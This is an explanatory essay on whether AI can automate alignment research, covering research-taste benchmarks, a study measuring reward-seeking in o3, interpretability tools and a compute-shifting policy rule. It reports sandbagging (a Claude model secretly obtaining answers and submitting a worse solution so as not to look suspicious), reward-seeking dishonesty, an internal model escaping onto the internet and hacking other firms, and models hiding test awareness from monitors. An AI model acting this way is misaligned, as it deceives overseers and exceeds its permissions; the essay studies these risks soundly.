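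Carlsmith describes two ways that checking an AI's safety research can fail. Evaluators may be unable to tell whether the work is good, even if the AI isn't sabotaging it. Or a power-seeking AI may deliberately do worse on safety research than on other work. Better evaluation helps with both, but sabotage is harder to catch because the AI is trying to hide it.

### How well AI directs experiments

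By 2026 there was evidence on whether AI can do research, not just carry out instructions. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments and learn from the results. The model being tested describes an experiment in words. A second AI, the same one in every run, writes the code and runs it on a single H100 chip. The first model then decides what to try next.

Each model had up to 40 hours of chip time for each of eight tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn gave the same budget and the same coding AI to 24 human experts, and took the best human attempt at each task as the standard. They then compared the chip time that each side needed:

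compute multiplier = expert's chip time to reach a given score ÷ model's chip time to reach the same score

Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the final results has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration, so models are improving more in how fast they reach good results than in how good those results are.

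This supports the premise that AI becomes useful before it becomes dangerous, since models can already direct some research efficiently and none has been able to overpower humanity. But Carlsmith's sweet spot requires AI that radically improves safety research, a much higher standard. Models are also already dangerous in lesser ways. IFP mentions an internal OpenAI model that got onto the open internet and hacked other companies' systems because OpenAI's controls were too weak to stop it.

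TasteVal is less informative about whether people can check the results, because Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that are easy to score. But they repeated four tasks with two models without telling the models the measure of success. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, the drops could be due to chance. The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage, because the experts had known the measure.

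If the multiplier keeps doubling every three months, models will make up for a halving in about three months. Unclear goals could delay automated alignment research for longer than that, because nobody has a reliable score for whether a superintelligence will stay aligned. Jaffe and Sherburn had a reliable score for marking the work, though they hid it from the models.

Alignment may also require new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI compare 540 of the models' submissions with the published literature, and it found none with a truly original component. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so perhaps the tasks didn't call for originality. The best human researchers began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation, which is more worrying than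 the lack of originality because a safety researcher with that habit could mistake a chance result for progress.

IFP reports a more direct test, in which Anthropic had its models propose and test hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. The models and two human researchers each had five to seven days. The models improved performance by 97%, while the researchers improved it by 23%. The result is impressive, but two people are a small comparison group, and the project again had a numerical measure of success.

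### When experts disagree about good research

Much safety research has no such number. A separate Anthropic benchmark, TASTE, tests whether models share the judgement of experienced safety researchers. For each of 92 pairs of research proposals, the model has to say which one the researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that other human researchers would agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time.

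At first, the experts' preferences matched those of other researchers 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after the experts discussed the proposals and the team kept only their more confident judgements. Claude Fable 5, the best of the models tested, scored 60% at its highest reasoning setting.

These figures are a problem for anyone who hopes to check AI research by asking experts. If researchers disagree about which proposal is better, an AI can't learn much from their verdicts, and a company can't use those verdicts to show that the AI's judgement is sound. However, the test was about proposals, and people may find it easier to judge a finished experiment.

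In the discussion of *TASTE*, one of the benchmark's creators distinguishes research that is easy to verify from research that is hard to verify, and judgement in safety research from judgement in capabilities research. It is easier to build tests around clear measurements than around human preferences, and the creator thinks it is unclear how well training on one hard-to-verify benchmark would carry over to others. So a model could become an excellent capabilities researcher while its judgement about alignment lagged behind. This is one of Carlsmith's practical worries, because it would give the capabilities loop a head start.

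### Models that learn to please the grader

Even a very capable AI is of little use as a researcher if it mainly tries to produce whatever scores well. During training, an automated grader scores a model's answers, and the model may learn to pursue high scores for their own sake. Such a model is hard to recognise because it behaves just like a well-aligned one whenever the grader rewards what its developers want.

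Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell whether a model seeks reward or aims to do what its developers want. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A model that aims to do what its developers want should follow the leadership's preference, whatever the grader rewards.

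The team applied this test to OpenAI's o3 at two stages of a training run meant only to improve capabilities, with no safety training. Each percentage comes from about 300 trials.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completing the task | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
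| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later model was willing to be honest mostly when it believed that honesty would earn a reward. To check the test, the researchers also trained three models, each to please a known party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). On short coding tasks, the test identified the correct party each time.

This is the best evidence so far for Carlsmith's worry about evaluation failures. A model that optimises for approval will do good safety research as long as its reviewers can recognise good research, and will otherwise produce work that only looks good to them. The same model could also pass an alignment test simply because it can predict what the testers want to see.

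The study doesn't show that models sabotage safety work, or that the released o3, which did have safety training, behaves like these versions. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, which mostly involve coding. They do cite one case closer to sabotage. Anthropic reports that a Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

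The study also weakens the circularity objection, because people devised a useful check on a model they had no reason to trust. When the researchers stated the grader's preference in a prompt, some models recognised the test and played along. Training the models on false documents to change their beliefs largely avoided this problem. Højmark and colleagues searched the answers for signs that the models doubted the documents and found no clear case, though a more capable model might be harder to fool.

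### Looking inside the model

If researchers can't judge a model from its behaviour, they could try interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations. Progress in interpretability also gives some idea of how quickly people can build a science of AI.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a complete account of a model, breaking it into understandable parts and describing how they interact. Lindsey (2026) explained in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team now focuses more on work that can help with safety immediately or within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025).

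Two leading teams have thus stopped aiming, at least for now, for the kind of complete understanding that a mature science of AI might provide. This is only weak evidence against the premise that people can solve alignment in the time available, because Lindsey's reasons are about urgency. Anthropic's team needs to investigate misbehaviour in models already in use, and newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A long halt would remove much of that pressure.

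*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) is more hopeful, and argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks tangle unrelated ideas together. In an older image model, almost none of the artificial neurons in the last layer made sense. With ordinary design improvements and the same size and training data, Cammarata finds 99–100% of them easy to interpret. He presents his argument as a working hypothesis, and knowing what single neurons do is still far from knowing what a model will do. But if he is right, the science may be closer than the two teams' change of course suggests.

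Partial methods are doing better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method for translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text. One AI turns the numbers that make up this activity into a description, and a second tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. The two train together until the recovered numbers closely match the originals. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

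Both translators start as copies of the model under examination, so a model that may be untrustworthy is, in a sense, used to interpret itself. Comparing the recovered numbers with the originals provides some protection, because a description that leaves out important information should make the recovery worse. This doesn't guarantee that the text is accurate, though, and the training doesn't directly reward accuracy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their findings with other methods. Anthropic now bases some of its monitoring on tools of this kind, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

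The easiest way to check a model is to read the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This can often catch problems, but it is becoming less effective. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The models that could help most with safety research may therefore be the hardest to check, unless tools that read a model's internal activity improve quickly enough to compensate.

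### Shifting resources at a threshold

Nobody can settle these premises in advance, which is a good reason to avoid a plan that works only if one of the two arguments is right. Governments could instead decide now how they will respond to particular evidence. IFP proposes such a rule in response to the AI company employees who asked for tools to pace automated research. Experts would identify the automated research activities most likely to cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute from that activity to safety research, to protecting society against new AI abilities, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

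Under this rule, safety research doesn't have to wait for more capable AI, and AI development doesn't have to wait for a finished science, but the balance between them changes at the threshold. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company spends 90% of its research compute on capabilities and 10% on safety, then moves to an even split. Assume that the pace of research is proportional to compute. Assume also, as Greenblatt estimated for the company roadmap, that when AI speeds up capabilities research by some factor, it speeds up safety research by that factor raised to the power of 0.6. The last four columns are multiples of today's pace.

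| AI's speed-up of capabilities research | Capabilities before the shift | Safety before the shift | Capabilities after | Safety after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 13 |
| 30 | 30 | 7.7 | 17 | 38 |
| 100 | 100 | 16 | 56 | 79 |
| 300 | 300 | 31 | 167 | 153 |

At a speed-up of 5, the company's AI would still improve almost three times as fast as today, while safety research would run 13 times as fast. IFP likewise expects that paced research could bring much faster progress than today's. But the advantage of a single shift shrinks as AI improves. Beyond a speed-up of about 240, capabilities research would again gain more than safety research, despite an even split. A rule with one threshold would therefore not be enough, and at some point the company would have to stop increasing capabilities altogether.

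The example assumes favorable conditions for safety research, since extra compute helps little if people can't check the results fast enough. If checking is the bottleneck, much of the money should go into better checks, and a longer pause may help more than a larger research budget.

A rule like this also requires measurements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) proposes tracking what share of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. The share of research done by AI could trigger the rule, and the division of compute would show whether the company had obeyed it. Anthropic wants its embedded evaluators to monitor such figures.

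IFP doesn't think automation justifies such a shift yet. It wants CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, to draw up guidelines in advance, without committing anyone to follow them. Writing them early is sensible because events could move faster than officials can respond. If the TasteVal multiplier keeps doubling every three months, it will grow 16-fold in a year. Across the 95% interval for the doubling time, that growth ranges from about fivefold to more than a hundredfold.

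The voluntary approach is weaker if companies are racing. A company that moves half its compute out of capabilities research may lose its lead to one that doesn't, and IFP recognises that policy shouldn't put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage. IFP proposes preparing verification so that governments can later agree on common limits, but until then the rule binds mainly those willing to follow it.

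IFP says much less about when a company may move its resources back. That decision depends on whether the safety research has worked. Good scores on ordinary alignment tests would be poor evidence of this, since an approval-seeking model would pass them too. A better condition would require the model to behave the same way whatever the grader appears to reward, and independent teams to confirm this with tools that read the model's internal activity.
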